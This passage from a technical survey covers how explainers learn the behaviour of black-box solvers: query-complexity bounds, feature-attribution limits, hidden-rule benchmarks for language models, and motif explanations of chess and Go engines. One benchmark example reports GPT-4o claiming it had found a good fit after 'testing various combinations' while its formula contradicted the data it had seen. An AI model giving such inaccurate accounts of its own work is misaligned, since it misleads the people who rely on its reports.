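The running time grows polynomially (no faster than some fixed power) with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. The result is the smallest automaton that behaves like the solver, even if the solver has redundant states, so exact learning guarantees behavioural faithfulness but not process faithfulness.

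The algorithm needs both kinds of query. An automaton that accepts a single 20-digit binary password has only 22 states, but each wrong guess eliminates just one password, so membership queries alone may take 1,048,575 attempts. According to *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples*, no method can learn every finite automaton in polynomial time from equivalence queries alone.

Angluin doubts that even a human expert could reliably answer equivalence queries, and suggests testing the proposed account on random inputs instead. If an account is wrong on at least 1% of inputs, it has less than a 1% chance of passing 500 random tests. Press and Golubev similarly test their explanations of engine moves on new positions. An account that passes is probably right on most inputs like those in the sample, but it may still be wrong on rare ones.

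### Certifying a single answer

Trimming a certificate takes one query per feature, so an image with a million pixels takes a million queries. In *The Query Complexity of Certification*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) study how far this number can be reduced. Suppose the answer depends on just one unknown feature, which is on. An explainer that changes one feature at a time may have to try nearly all of them. One that switches off half of the features at once learns which half contains the important one, and can repeat this on that half until it finds the feature. This takes five queries for 20 features and 20 queries for a million. Blanc and colleagues prove that if each query differs from an earlier one in only a single feature, the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of features, even in this simple case.

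Their own algorithm certifies any answer of a monotone function in about k⁸ log n queries, where n is the number of features and k is a certificate size that suffices for every input. It starts with no features, adds the most influential ones, and then trims that small set. A feature's influence is the probability that flipping it changes the answer when the other features are random. In the 20-feature example, if each feature is on 60% of the time, the influence of x1 is 47% and that of x3 is 23%. Any method needs at least about k log n queries in the worst case, so the log n factor is unavoidable, but a lower power of k may be possible. With a million features and k = 3, the formula gives about 130,000 queries, ignoring constant factors. With k = 5 it gives nearly eight million, which is more than plain trimming needs.

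Without monotonicity, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with k. Suppose the answer is "yes" only when 20 of 100,000 features have particular values, some on and some off. If all the features are on, the answer is "no", and any one of the 20 that would have to be off for a "yes" is enough to certify it. But nearly every query returns "no" and reveals almost nothing about which features matter. Blanc and colleagues' bound implies that, if the combination is random, an explainer with 1,000 queries has less than a 0.5% chance of finding a certificate of 20 features or fewer.

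An explainer can still find small certificates with few queries. Suppose it knows that three features are always enough to certify an answer from a 20-feature solver, which need not be monotone. It can list all 1,140 sets of three features and run the solver on random inputs. It discards a set whenever an input matches the original on those three features but gets a different answer. Blanc and colleagues' formula implies that after 88 random inputs, there is at least a 99% probability that all the remaining sets are certificates.

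Random inputs work badly when a "yes" is rare. If all 20 features have to be on, only one of the 1,048,576 inputs gives a "yes", and 1,000 random queries have about a 0.1% chance of hitting it. But an explainer asked to explain that "yes" already has the input, because the solver found it. The explainer can switch off each feature in turn and see the answer change every time, so 20 queries prove that the certificate needs all 20 features. This holds even without monotonicity, because any feature that changes the answer when switched off alone belongs to every certificate. A weaker explainer can therefore benefit from the solver's search without being able to repeat it. It gets no such help when asked what would have turned a typical "no" into a "yes".

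Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, drop the assumption of monotonicity and accept approximate certificates, which are sets of features that, when held fixed, leave the answer unchanged for all but a small share ε of random settings of the other features. Their algorithm uses a decision tree, a branching series of questions about features that ends in an answer. A tree that imitates a complicated solver may be too large to build, so the algorithm works out only the path that the given input follows, then tests the features on that path with random queries.

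The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features, the average certificate size, 1/ε and 1/δ, where δ is the share of inputs for which the method may fail. The features must be binary, and random inputs must be drawn with equal probability. These conditions weaken the result for rare answers. If only one input in a million gives a "yes", "it returns 'no' whatever the features are" is an excellent approximate certificate for all the others, and the guarantee need not cover the "yes" input. Chess positions from real games are a tiny and unusual share of all possible arrangements of pieces, so a guarantee about random arrangements provides little assurance about them.

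### Hard even with full access

A certificate with no superfluous features may still be much larger than the smallest one. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews results showing that finding the smallest is NP-hard, even if the solver is a decision tree that the explainer can read in full. NP-hard means that nobody knows a fast method for all cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Giving the explainer access to the solver's internals would therefore not remove the difficulty.

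For decision trees, even finding an approximate certificate without superfluous features is NP-hard. One complication is that fixing another feature can make the answer less certain. Suppose a solver with two features returns "yes" unless x1 is on and x2 is off, and the input to explain has both on. Random inputs give a "yes" 75% of the time with neither feature fixed, 50% with x1 fixed, and 100% with both fixed. An explainer that adds one feature at a time and tracks this percentage would conclude that fixing x1 made the explanation worse.

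Bassan and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with a global explanation, which uses the same features for every input and averages over inputs. In the two-feature example, the chance that a random input gets the same answer as the original averages 62.5% with nothing fixed, 75% with x1 fixed and 100% with both fixed. The average never falls as more features are fixed, so simple trimming works. When the explainer takes its probabilities from a fixed dataset, it can find a global explanation without superfluous features in polynomial time for any black box. This is surprising because a single answer is usually expected to be easier to explain than general behaviour. But a global explanation only identifies which features matter on average, whereas the driver wants to know about this morning's route.

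### The nearest change that flips the answer

A driver who asks "Why not over the bridge?" may want to know the smallest change that would make the planner choose the bridge. *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for monotone functions. The obvious method is to try changing each feature alone, then each pair of features, and so on. In the 20-feature example, none of the 20 single-feature changes works, but six of the 190 pairs do, each with one feature from {x1, x2} and one from {x3, x4, x5}. Finding all six this way takes 210 queries. With 1,000 features, it would take 500,500.

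Their algorithm needs about

S^O(Δ) × log d

queries, where d is the number of features and Δ is the number of changes needed. S is the function's sensitivity, the largest number of features that could each flip the answer on their own, taken over all inputs. In the example S is 3 and Δ is 2. If someone adds hundreds of irrelevant features, S and Δ stay the same and only the logarithm grows. The algorithm follows the input's path through a decision tree and then explores only nearby paths. Blanc and colleagues also prove that every method needs a number of queries exponential in Δ in the worst case. "The answer would change if these two things were different" can therefore be cheap to discover, while a counterfactual that requires ten simultaneous changes may be out of reach.

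With more than two values per feature, an explainer also has to decide what kind of counterfactual it is looking for. It might look for a part of the input where any change is guaranteed to change the answer, but there may be no such part. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, use the example of a program that recommends an outing. On a freezing day, it sends a friend who likes reading to the cinema. Changing only the weather or only the hobby doesn't guarantee a different answer, because the program also recommends the cinema to a reader on a mild day and to a climber on a freezing one. Changing both doesn't guarantee it either, because a skier on a mild day also goes to the cinema.

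Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always find an explanation with this guarantee. It is easy to find a weaker claim, such as "if it had been hot, the program would have recommended the beach". The impossibility comes from the form of the explanation, so a stronger explainer would do no better. The result does not hold if every feature has only two values, because there is then only one way to change each feature.

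### Scores that lose what the queries found

Many explanations reduce a large number of queries to one score per feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies scores with two properties. Completeness means the scores add up to the difference between the solver's output for the input being explained and its average output over a set of reference inputs called the baseline. Linearity means if the output is a sum of separate contributions from the features, each feature gets the score its contribution would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, have both properties.

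Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule for reading the scores can reliably tell a user, for every model in a rich class such as neural networks, whether the output would rise or fall if a feature increased slightly. The rule's worst-case chance of being right about models whose output would rise, plus its worst-case chance of being right about those whose output would fall, is at most 1, a total that a coin flip also achieves.

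Suppose a solver has one numerical input, t, and outputs 0 at both the baseline, t = 0, and the actual input, t = 1. Completeness then forces the score to be 0. But the output could be t(t − 1), which is rising at t = 1, t(1 − t), which is falling there, or 0 everywhere. One more query, at t = 1.01, would distinguish these three possibilities.

SHAP has a similar difficulty with the 20-feature rule. It uses Shapley values, which measure the average change each feature makes when the features are switched on in a random order, starting with all of them off. The scores are 0.3 each for x1 and x2, and about 0.13 each for x3, x4 and x5. They identify the five features that matter, which switching features off one at a time failed to do, but they don't show which features work together. Switching off x1 and x2, which have 60% of the total score, leaves the answer at "yes", while switching off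 x1 and x3, which have about 43%, changes it to "no".

Such mistakes have practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a measure of patient survival. That inference is not valid in general. They also found, in experiments on eight standard datasets, that the scores could mislead on average. Their theorem has exceptions, including linear models, and it is not an argument against querying models. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on relevant inputs.

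### Inputs that never occur

The query bounds assume that the explainer can try any combination of features, including impossible ones. Suppose that in real inputs x5 is always on when x3 is on. Then x3 and x4 are enough in practice, but the trimming procedure keeps x5 because it tests inputs with x3 on and x5 off, which never occur. The resulting certificate is true but larger than necessary. A more serious problem is that an explainer that relies on impossible inputs could describe behaviour that never occurs on real ones. For example, a chess engine's response to a board without a king may have nothing to do with how it handles real positions.

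Angluin anticipated this problem in 1988, pointing out that a program learning from a doctor might be able to specify the tumour features to ask about but not produce a realistic X-ray showing them. She suggested asking about general descriptions instead of complete cases. A doctor could answer such questions, but an image classifier can't because it accepts only images.

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write the altered inputs. To estimate how much a restaurant's atmosphere affects a classifier's rating of a review, they prompt the language model to change what the review says about atmosphere while keeping fixed the other topics that could distort the comparison. They then run the classifier on both versions of each review. The average difference in its output is the estimated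 causal effect of atmosphere.

They call a method order-faithful if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger average effect. They prove that a method based on approximate counterfactuals is order-faithful whatever process produces the data. They also prove that for any method that uses only observed data, there is always a small modification of that process that makes the method's ranking wrong.

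A simple case shows why observed data are not enough. Suppose x1 and x2 have the same value in every past record. One solver returns x1 and another returns x2, so their records are identical. A method that uses only the records must rank x1 and x2 the same way for both solvers, which is wrong for at least one of them. A single query with x1 on and x2 off distinguishes the solvers. Gat and colleagues' proof generalizes this idea by adding a hidden factor that reverses the order of two effects but leaves the method's explanation unchanged.

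The guarantee for counterfactuals depends on strong assumptions. The explainer has to know which concepts influence which others, and the rewritten texts have to get the same predictions on average as true counterfactuals would. If the language model also makes a review angrier whenever it rewrites one to criticize the atmosphere, the estimated effect of that criticism will include the effect of anger. Order-faithfulness is also a modest standard, since it doesn't require the effect sizes to be right. Gat and colleagues consider it necessary for describing a model's reasoning, but it isn't enough for process faithfulness because it concerns only outputs.

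The language model has to write a controlled variation of a text, which is part of questioning ability, but it does not have to predict the classifier's output. The same rewritten reviews work for questioning any number of classifiers. In tests with 24 kinds of change and five classifiers, explanations based on rewritten reviews performed very well. But a language model that can rewrite a restaurant review can probably also judge how favourable it is, so these tests do not show how the method would work for an explainer much weaker than the solver.

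### What the bounds depend on

These bounds depend on the number of features, the size of the certificates, the sensitivity, the number of states and whether the function is monotone. Nearly all of these are properties of the solver and of how its inputs are described, and none of the bounds includes a term for the explainer's solving ability. An explainer as strong as the solver would face the same lower bounds if it knew nothing more about the function and could only run it.

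Solving ability can still help indirectly, by giving the explainer better expectations. Angluin shows that if the solver must be one of N known functions, log₂ N equivalence queries are enough, as long as the explainer can always propose a function that matches the majority of the remaining functions on every input. A strong player who could narrow a million possible accounts of an engine to a thousand would need about ten fewer queries. This works only if the true account is among the thousand, and expectations drawn from human play may be wrong exactly where the engine is superhuman.

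Strength may matter more in finding counterexamples. Random tests find common errors in an account, but a rare error may go unnoticed until someone works out where to look, which could require real skill at the task. Computer scientists have studied a related problem called program checking, in which a weak checker tests whether a stronger program's answers are correct.

The query bounds also don't account for the difficulty of choosing features. In the 20-feature example, someone has already divided the input into x1 to x20, and the rule is short when written with those features. For a chess position, the explainer could use individual pieces, pawn structures or threats as features, and an engine's preference might have a small certificate under one choice but not under another. Choosing the features may well require knowledge of chess, and no theorem about the number of queries establishes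 how much.

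## Experiments with hidden rules whose answer is known

Hidden-rule experiments measure how well an explainer asks questions, which the query bounds don't cover. Researchers write a rule, hide it inside a program, let a language model question the program, and check the model's explanation against the rule. Most of the rules are easy to follow once stated, so a model that fails probably has trouble with the questioning rather than the task itself.

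*Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on three kinds of black box. One hundred boxes held short programs that take a list of whole numbers and, for example, return the third. Another 46 held formal languages, which are rules about which strings of letters are valid, such as any number of As followed by the same number of Bs. GPT-4o could submit a string and learn whether it was valid.

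The remaining boxes held a formula from economics for the value, or utility, of a basket of goods:

U = (a₁x₁ʳ + a₂x₂ʳ + … + aₙxₙʳ)^(1/r)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the quantities of the goods, the weights a₁ to aₙ add up to 1, and r sets how easily more of one good makes up for less of another. GPT-4o had to work out the weights and r. It could submit two baskets and receive an answer about which had the higher utility, but not the utilities themselves.

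In one condition, GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 random examples of a box's behaviour and then had to state the rule. In the other, it received 10 random examples and could query the box for up to 5, 10, 20 or 50 rounds. In each round it could submit an input, check a prediction or stop. A second version of GPT-4o compared each stated program or language with the true one and scored the match out of ten. For the formula, the score was 1 minus the root-mean-square error in the estimated numbers.

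Half of the marks for programs reward simplicity, and the other half depend on whether the stated program handles its variables the same way as the hidden one. An explanation that gave the right output for every list could therefore lose marks for using different steps, even though no query could have revealed the hidden program's steps. Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o predict outputs for new inputs. The results followed the marks closely for programs, but diverged from them at some levels of difficulty for languages and the formula.

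For comparison, they ran Bayesian inference. This method starts with a set of possible rules and gives each a weight, usually more for simpler rules. After each example, it shifts weight towards the rules that fit. The set included the true rule, an advantage GPT-4o did not have. The method's score therefore suggests how much an ideal reader could have learned from the examples.

### What choosing the queries added

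With a few random examples, GPT-4o did better than Bayesian inference on programs and languages, perhaps because it already knew many common rules. But its scores peaked at about 10 examples, and 90 more did not help. Bayesian inference kept improving on all three kinds of box, so the extra examples contained useful information.

GPT-4o's scores rose on all three when it could choose its own queries, and kept rising with more rounds. One language requires equal numbers of As and Bs, followed by twice as many Cs as As. After seeing examples such as AAABBBCCCCCC, GPT-4o tested strings with other counts. The box rejected ABCCCC and accepted AABBCCCC, and GPT-4o found the right rule. The random examples for languages were all valid strings, so GPT-4o could see a rejection only by testing strings of its own.

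The gain could have come from better data or from the process of choosing it. Geng and colleagues ran Bayesian inference on the data from GPT-4o's queries and found that it was not generally more informative than random examples. They also gave the same data to a fresh run of GPT-4o, which had not chosen the queries, and it scored lower than the original run on all three kinds of box. They conclude that part of the benefit comes from testing one's own hypotheses, as psychologists have found with people.

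However, this replay changed two things at once, because the fresh run had not chosen the queries and also lacked the written analysis that led to them. Another of their comparisons suggests that the analysis matters a good deal. GPT-4o scored 44% higher on languages, 17% higher on programs and 9% higher on the formula when it could analyse the results freely after every five queries than when it did no analysis. A replay that included the original run's notes would help separate the two effects. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a later benchmark in which models investigate hidden force laws, has an optional mode that randomises the starting conditions of each experiment, which separates skill at designing experiments from skill at reasoning about the results.

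Geng and colleagues also gave GPT-4o's queries and their answers to Meta's Llama 3.3. Llama did about as well as with random examples, or slightly better, but consistently worse than when it asked its own questions. So an explainer that only hands over its queries and answers has not explained much, even to another capable model.

### Overcomplication and overlooking

Two human experts examined 20 bad failures for each kind of box, all from the condition with random examples only. The two common faults were overcomplication, in which the model reads too much into the data and states an unnecessarily elaborate rule, and overlooking, in which it neglects the data or draws a conclusion too vague to be useful. Overcomplication accounted for 17 of the 20 failures on programs, and overlooking for 16 on the formula. On languages, 8 failures were overcomplication, 11 were overlooking, and 1 was neither.

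One hidden program returned the third number in a list. GPT-4o said that the program sorted the list and returned the third smallest number. Geng and colleagues class this as overcomplication, but GPT-4o had also ignored its data. In the first example, the program returned 5 for the list 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51, whose third smallest number is 51. An answer can therefore have both faults, and the counts depend on which one the experts considered more important.

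A clearer case of overlooking involved a language in which every valid string is three copies of a shorter one, such as ABABAB. GPT-4o said that the strings repeat patterns of A and B, and that the repetition "can be consistent or vary within the string". This describes almost any string of As and Bs. On one version of the formula, GPT-4o claimed to have found a good fit after "testing various combinations", but the formula it gave chose the wrong basket in the first comparison it had seen.

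The benefit of querying also varied with the difficulty of the rule. It shrank as programs had more operations, grew as the formula had more goods (up to the maximum of six), and was similar at every level for languages. Geng and colleagues suggest that querying helps most on simple rules when the usual fault is overcomplication, and on hard rules when the usual fault is overlooking. This fits their results, but they tested only three kinds of box, so other differences between programs and the formula could also be responsible.

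They repeated the main experiments with Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Querying helped in nearly every case. DeepSeek-R1 was somewhat able to keep learning from additional random examples, but overall it was not significantly better than the models without long reasoning. All four models date from 2024 or January 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

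### Finding the revealing input

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), an earlier benchmark, used a wider range of hidden functions. It has more than 2,000, including mathematical functions, operations on text, and functions that respond to words about a hidden concept such as road transport. GPT-4, the best explainer tested, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

They compared three ways of investigating the boxes that respond to concepts and those that apply a factual relation, such as matching a country to its capital. The explainer could choose all its own queries, work only from ten prepared examples, or start with the examples and then ask more. A separate model judged each description by using it to pick the matching example out of three, so a useless description would score about 33%.

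| Explainer and type of box | Own queries only | Prepared examples only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, concepts | 39% | 81% | 88% |
| GPT-4, concepts | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5, relations | 37% | 64% | 68% |
| GPT-4, relations | 78% | 74% | 92% |

The prepared examples helped so much because two of the ten were related to the function and came from a list written by people who knew the answer. Without them, the models tended to begin with words like "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to spiders or to *The New York Times*. With the examples, GPT-3.5 did about as well on concepts as GPT-4. A weaker explainer that is explaining a particular answer already has such an example from the solver, but an explainer looking for unusual behaviour does not. GPT-4 often missed small exceptions, such as Asian countries in a function that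 otherwise returns a country's capital.

Even a revealing query doesn't help if the explainer misreads the result. GPT-4 tested one mathematical function on every whole number from −50 to 50. The outputs fell steeply between 5 and 8, but GPT-4 reported that they fell between −6 and 0.

Success rates also depend heavily on how strict the test is. GPT-4's verbal descriptions of text operations passed the three-way test 82% of the time, but only 23% of the programs it wrote for them reproduced the hidden function's outputs exactly. A description can pass the three-way test while getting most of the details wrong, because it only has to rule out two unrelated functions.

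### Testing a hypothesis where it should fail

More recent experiments have studied why models choose uninformative queries. Many adapt a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and let them test other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers, but many people guessed something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two, and tried triples like 8, 10, 12. Every such test returns "yes", so these tests can't show that the guess is too narrow. Only 6 of 29 people were right the first time they announced a rule.

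In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 model configurations 80 games of this kind, with up to 45 turns each. GPT-4o found the rule in 11% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73%. Configurations found more of the rules if they more often tested triples that their current guess ruled out. For the six that reasoned at length, prompts that encouraged such tests raised average success from 42% to 56%. This is better evidence than the correlation that such tests help, because only the instructions changed.

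Better queries don't explain all of the progress. Jhaveri and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen3 models with long reasoning switched on and off. The largest found 41% of the rules with reasoning and 33% without, although its queries challenged its own guess much less often when it reasoned. It must have improved in some other way, such as drawing better conclusions from the answers or thinking of better guesses.

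*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used categories of things instead of numbers. A model might see a bat, a bird and a tarsier, guess "vertebrates" and need to find out that the rule is "animals". Testing three insects would reveal the mistake, but testing fish would not, because fish fit both rules. GPT-5.2-Chat did best of the 12 models, winning 75% of the games. Models that more often tried to confirm their guesses tended to fail more. But Bertolazzi and colleagues deliberately built the games so that the initial guess would usually be too narrow. If a guess is too broad, testing cases that it covers is the right strategy. A weaker explainer of a chess engine doesn't know in advance which kind of mistake it has made, so it needs to test both cases that its guess covers and cases that it doesn't.

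Researchers can also let an algorithm, rather than the language model, choose the queries. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026), the model writes many programs that might explain the examples so far. The algorithm runs these candidates on a set of possible inputs and chooses the input whose answer is expected to narrow down the candidates most. With eight equally likely candidates, an input that splits them four against four yields one bit of information, while a seven-to-one split yields 0.54 bits on average. The algorithm then discards the candidates that gave the wrong answer. It stops when a group of programs that behave alike holds more than half of the total weight.

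They tested this on *CodeARC* (2025), a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions, with six fairly small open models. The algorithm improved accuracy for five of the six by up to 22 percentage points, compared with letting the model choose its own queries. It made the sixth worse, and the best accuracy was only 42%. When the algorithm chose inputs for their expected information, it took fewer rounds than when it chose them at random, but the final accuracy was about the same. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from keeping many candidates and checking each one against every answer.

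The remaining problem was largely with the candidate programs. The right one was often missing, and the models were overconfident, so the group of programs with the most weight was correct far less often than its weight implied.

When an explanation is written as a program, every answer can be checked mechanically. GPT-4o's claim about the third smallest number would have failed such a check. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) translates rules in plain English, such as "there must be a red block touching a pyramid", into code and runs them on the scenes seen so far. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that keeps its whole theory of an unfamiliar environment as a program and revises it as evidence comes in. The agent solved all 21 public games in DiG-bench, a collection of games with hidden rules.

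### Harder worlds

Current models still do poorly when the rule is less tidy and nobody tells them what to look for. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a simulated room of balls and boxes. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one physical law differed from ordinary physics, but the models were not told to look for it. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, discovered the law in 16.7% of its runs on those scenes, and the other models never did. When Yang and colleagues told Astra that laws might differ and gave it a clue about each scene, its rate rose to 28.6%. The second figure is more relevant here, because an explainer normally knows which behaviour it has to explain.

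Some of Astra's experiments were excellent. In one scene, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, which could mean that they swapped colours or that each flipped to the other colour. Astra then collided two red balls, which would both turn blue if the rule was flipping, but both stayed red, as they would under swapping.

The low success rate partly reflects strict marking. A report counted as a discovery only if it identified the law, including its conditions and any measurable constants, and supported every claim with experiments. Astra's reports met the standard for evidence 97.6% of the time but gave the complete law only 19.0% of the time. In one scene, for example, Astra correctly reported that the red balls it had tested attracted each other, but did not establish how the force depended on distance or whether it applied to other red balls. Many of these reports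 are true but partial explanations, which Rudin's argument does not rule out. Claude Opus 5 named the right law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports had adequate evidence.

Raising the turn limit from 100 to 500 did not help Astra, which stopped after about 40 turns either way, sometimes with questions still open. In the scene with ordinary physics, judges rejected 36.1% of reports across all models, either for claiming a strange law that did not exist or for explaining normal behaviour without enough support. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could work out which variables influence which others. On the hardest levels, being able to intervene did not reliably improve their answers, though the experiment had only eight repetitions and the differences were not statistically significant.

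### Boxes that are no stronger than the explainer

GPT-4o can easily return the third number in a list. It missed that rule because it drew the wrong conclusion from its examples, and greater skill at the task would not have helped. Hidden-rule experiments are good at exposing this kind of failure, but their successes are harder to generalize to strong solvers. In the *FIND* tests with concepts and relations, the box was Vicuna-13B, a language model considerably weaker than GPT-4, so the explainer was stronger than the system it was explaining.

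A hidden rule could be easy to state but too hard for the explainer to carry out. Suppose a box returns the largest prime factor of any whole number. The explainer could not factor a 600-digit number made from two large primes, but it could multiply two 300-digit primes and submit the product. If the box returned the larger prime each time, the explainer would have good evidence for the rule on problems it could not solve itself. Neither Geng and colleagues nor Schwettmann and colleagues used rules like this. The method requires building a problem from its answer, which is rarely practical in chess.

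Geng and colleagues tried one kind of box closer to chess, a game in which players win by placing enough pieces in a row. GPT-4o had to discover the winning condition, such as three in a column, on boards from 2×2 to 9×9 squares. Choosing its own queries did not improve its score. For each query, GPT-4o had to set up a board and propose a move, and a move that does not finish the game reveals little about how to win. Geng and colleagues suspect that useful queries took too many reasoning steps to construct. If so, GPT-4o needed some skill at playing even this simple game to ask a good question about it.

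## Experiments with chess and Go engines

A chess or Go engine is clearly a stronger solver than the language model explaining it. Stockfish 18, the strongest chess engine, examines millions of positions per second and plays far better than any human, while Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues note in *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) that language models still play well below human experts. An engine is also easy to query because it can evaluate any legal position. But unlike with a hidden rule, researchers have no known correct explanation to check the explainer's answer against, and even the engine's evaluations can be wrong. In tests with mirrored boards, strong engines have scored equivalent positions differently.

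Engines score a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A player with a lead of 75 to 125 centipawns has roughly a 57% to 61% chance of winning. A ply is one move by one player. The principal variation is the line of play that the engine rates best for both sides. It shows where a move leads, but a reader who is much weaker than the engine may not see why the final position is good.

### Why this move rather than that one

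To explain why Stockfish rates one move above another, Press and Golubev look for motifs that tend to be true of the board after the better move and false after the worse one. The benefit of a good move may not appear for several turns, so they compare positions later in the game.

Press and Golubev started from 100 positions in master games where the best move led to an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns and the second-best was at least 75 centipawns worse. Stockfish played on for at least six plies from both the best move and a weaker alternative, then branched into several plausible lines. For each starting position, this produced 12 "positives", in which the advantage remains, and 12 "negatives", which follow the weaker move and lack the advantage. They kept only quiet positions, with no check and no obvious capture, because a position in the middle of an exchange can be misleading.

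Each starting position also has eight "nearby negatives". A nearby negative follows the best move and shares its line of play with a positive until the last two plies. The player with the advantage then makes a weaker move, and the opponent's best reply removes the advantage. The two boards look very similar, so a motif that describes only their general appearance will usually be true of both.

The language model sees four positives and four negatives and writes each motif as a short Python function that returns True or False for any board. Press and Golubev score the function on 24 positions the model has not seen, eight of each kind. The score is the function's accuracy on the kind it does worst on.

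For one position, Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, proposed the motif that White's queen is on d1 and Black's is on a5. This motif fitted the examples the model had seen, but it was also true of all eight nearby negatives, so it scored zero. White's later mistake had lost the advantage without moving either queen. For another position, GPT-5.5 proposed that an advanced White bishop attacks a square next to Black's king. This motif was right about at least seven of the eight positions in every group, for a score of 87.5%. It describes a threat that could matter in many games, whereas the queens' squares were a coincidence of one game.

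### Searching for motifs that hold in general

Successes like the bishop motif were rare when language models worked only from the eight example boards. Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp (short for "binary properties"), first builds a stock of general motifs. It uses 200,000 positions from games between strong online players, all scored by Stockfish. The player to move is ahead by 125 to 250 centipawns in half of them and behind by the same amount in the other half. The search runs for 100 rounds, each with four steps:

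1. The language model proposes one motif as a Python function.
2. A program runs the function on the winning and losing positions and measures the gap between the two. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true of 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a gap of 56 percentage points.
3. The program rejects any motif with a gap of one point or less. It also rejects a motif if more than 70% of the winning positions where it holds already satisfy an existing motif. If the new motif has the larger gap, it replaces the old one instead.
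4. The language model receives the result, often with positions on which the motif failed, and tries again.

In one run, the model proposed a motif called "material-rebalancing tactical shot". The motif matched 4.3% of winning positions and 6.1% of losing ones, so the program rejected it and returned three losing positions that it had wrongly matched. GPT-4o's false claims about hidden rules were not checked in this way.

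To explain a particular move, BinProp checks every motif in the stock against the four positives and four negatives. A motif's "fit" is the share of positives on which it is true or the share of negatives on which it is false, whichever is lower. BinProp multiplies the fit by the motif's gap and returns the three motifs with the highest products. If "ahead in material" is true of two of the four positives and false of all four negatives, its fit is 50% and its product is 0.28. A motif with a gap of 12 points gets only 0.12, even if it fits all eight boards.

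This rule strongly favours material, but the exact ranking seems to matter little. In tests with four models, choosing at random among motifs with a fit of at least 50% worked about as well. But the fit requirement was essential. When Press and Golubev ranked the motifs from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 by gap alone, the model's average score was 17.8% with the requirement and 1.6% without it.

Press and Golubev's procedure, not the language model, chooses the positions to ask about. BinProp therefore tests only part of questioning ability, which is drawing conclusions from the answers and finding concepts to express them. The language model also doesn't have to calculate, because Stockfish has already played out the continuations.

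Press and Golubev tested eight language models on chess and then on Go, where the engine KataGo supplied the evaluations. The table gives average scores over 100 positions in each game. "Direct" means the model worked only from the example boards.

| Model | Chess, direct | Chess, BinProp | Go, direct | Go, BinProp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.102 | 0.174 | 0.109 | 0.264 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 0.300 |
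| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.173 | 0.214 | 0.051 | 0.149 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.079 | 0.216 | 0.141 | 0.274 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.051 | 0.233 | 0.141 | 0.299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.085 | 0.254 | 0.181 | 0.303 |
| Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 | 0.190 | 0.301 |
| Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 | 0.159 | 0.314 |

BinProp raised every model's chess score, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gain may be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero. Fable 5 went from the worst score to the best. Its chess knowledge was the same both times, but BinProp let it test 100 ideas against the engine's evaluations.

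BinProp also had far more data and computing time than direct prompting, so the table doesn't show which part of the method helped. In shorter runs, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each scored higher when they proposed motifs without seeing how earlier ones had done, which casts some doubt on the value of the feedback, although Press and Golubev ran this comparison only once per model. The program still filtered those motifs against the scored positions, so the filter may account for most of the improvement.

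In shogi, BinProp improved the scores of all eight models. In draughts it improved seven, but Fable 5's score fell from 0.355 to 0.241.

Press and Golubev also applied the Go motifs to a famous superhuman move, AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's team had put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. Press and Golubev compared an eight-ply continuation of that move with continuations of KataGo's top three alternatives, and found three motifs that held only after AlphaGo's move. This is weak evidence, because many properties will distinguish one board from three others. The evaluations also came from KataGo, so the motifs may not explain why AlphaGo chose the move.

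### What a score of 0.296 means

The scores are hard to interpret because each one comes from a motif's worst group. If a motif's answers were coin flips, about half would be right overall. But with three groups of eight boards, the worst group would average about 2.8 correct answers, a score of 0.35, which is higher than any chess score in the table.

BinProp's motifs are still more informative than coin flips. The boards in a group resemble one another, so a real motif tends to give most of them the same answer. It can be right about nearly every board in one group and score close to zero on another. A coin would almost never reach the bishop motif's 87.5%. But an erratic motif could gain an unfair advantage from this scoring, and the average does not show how many explanations were good.

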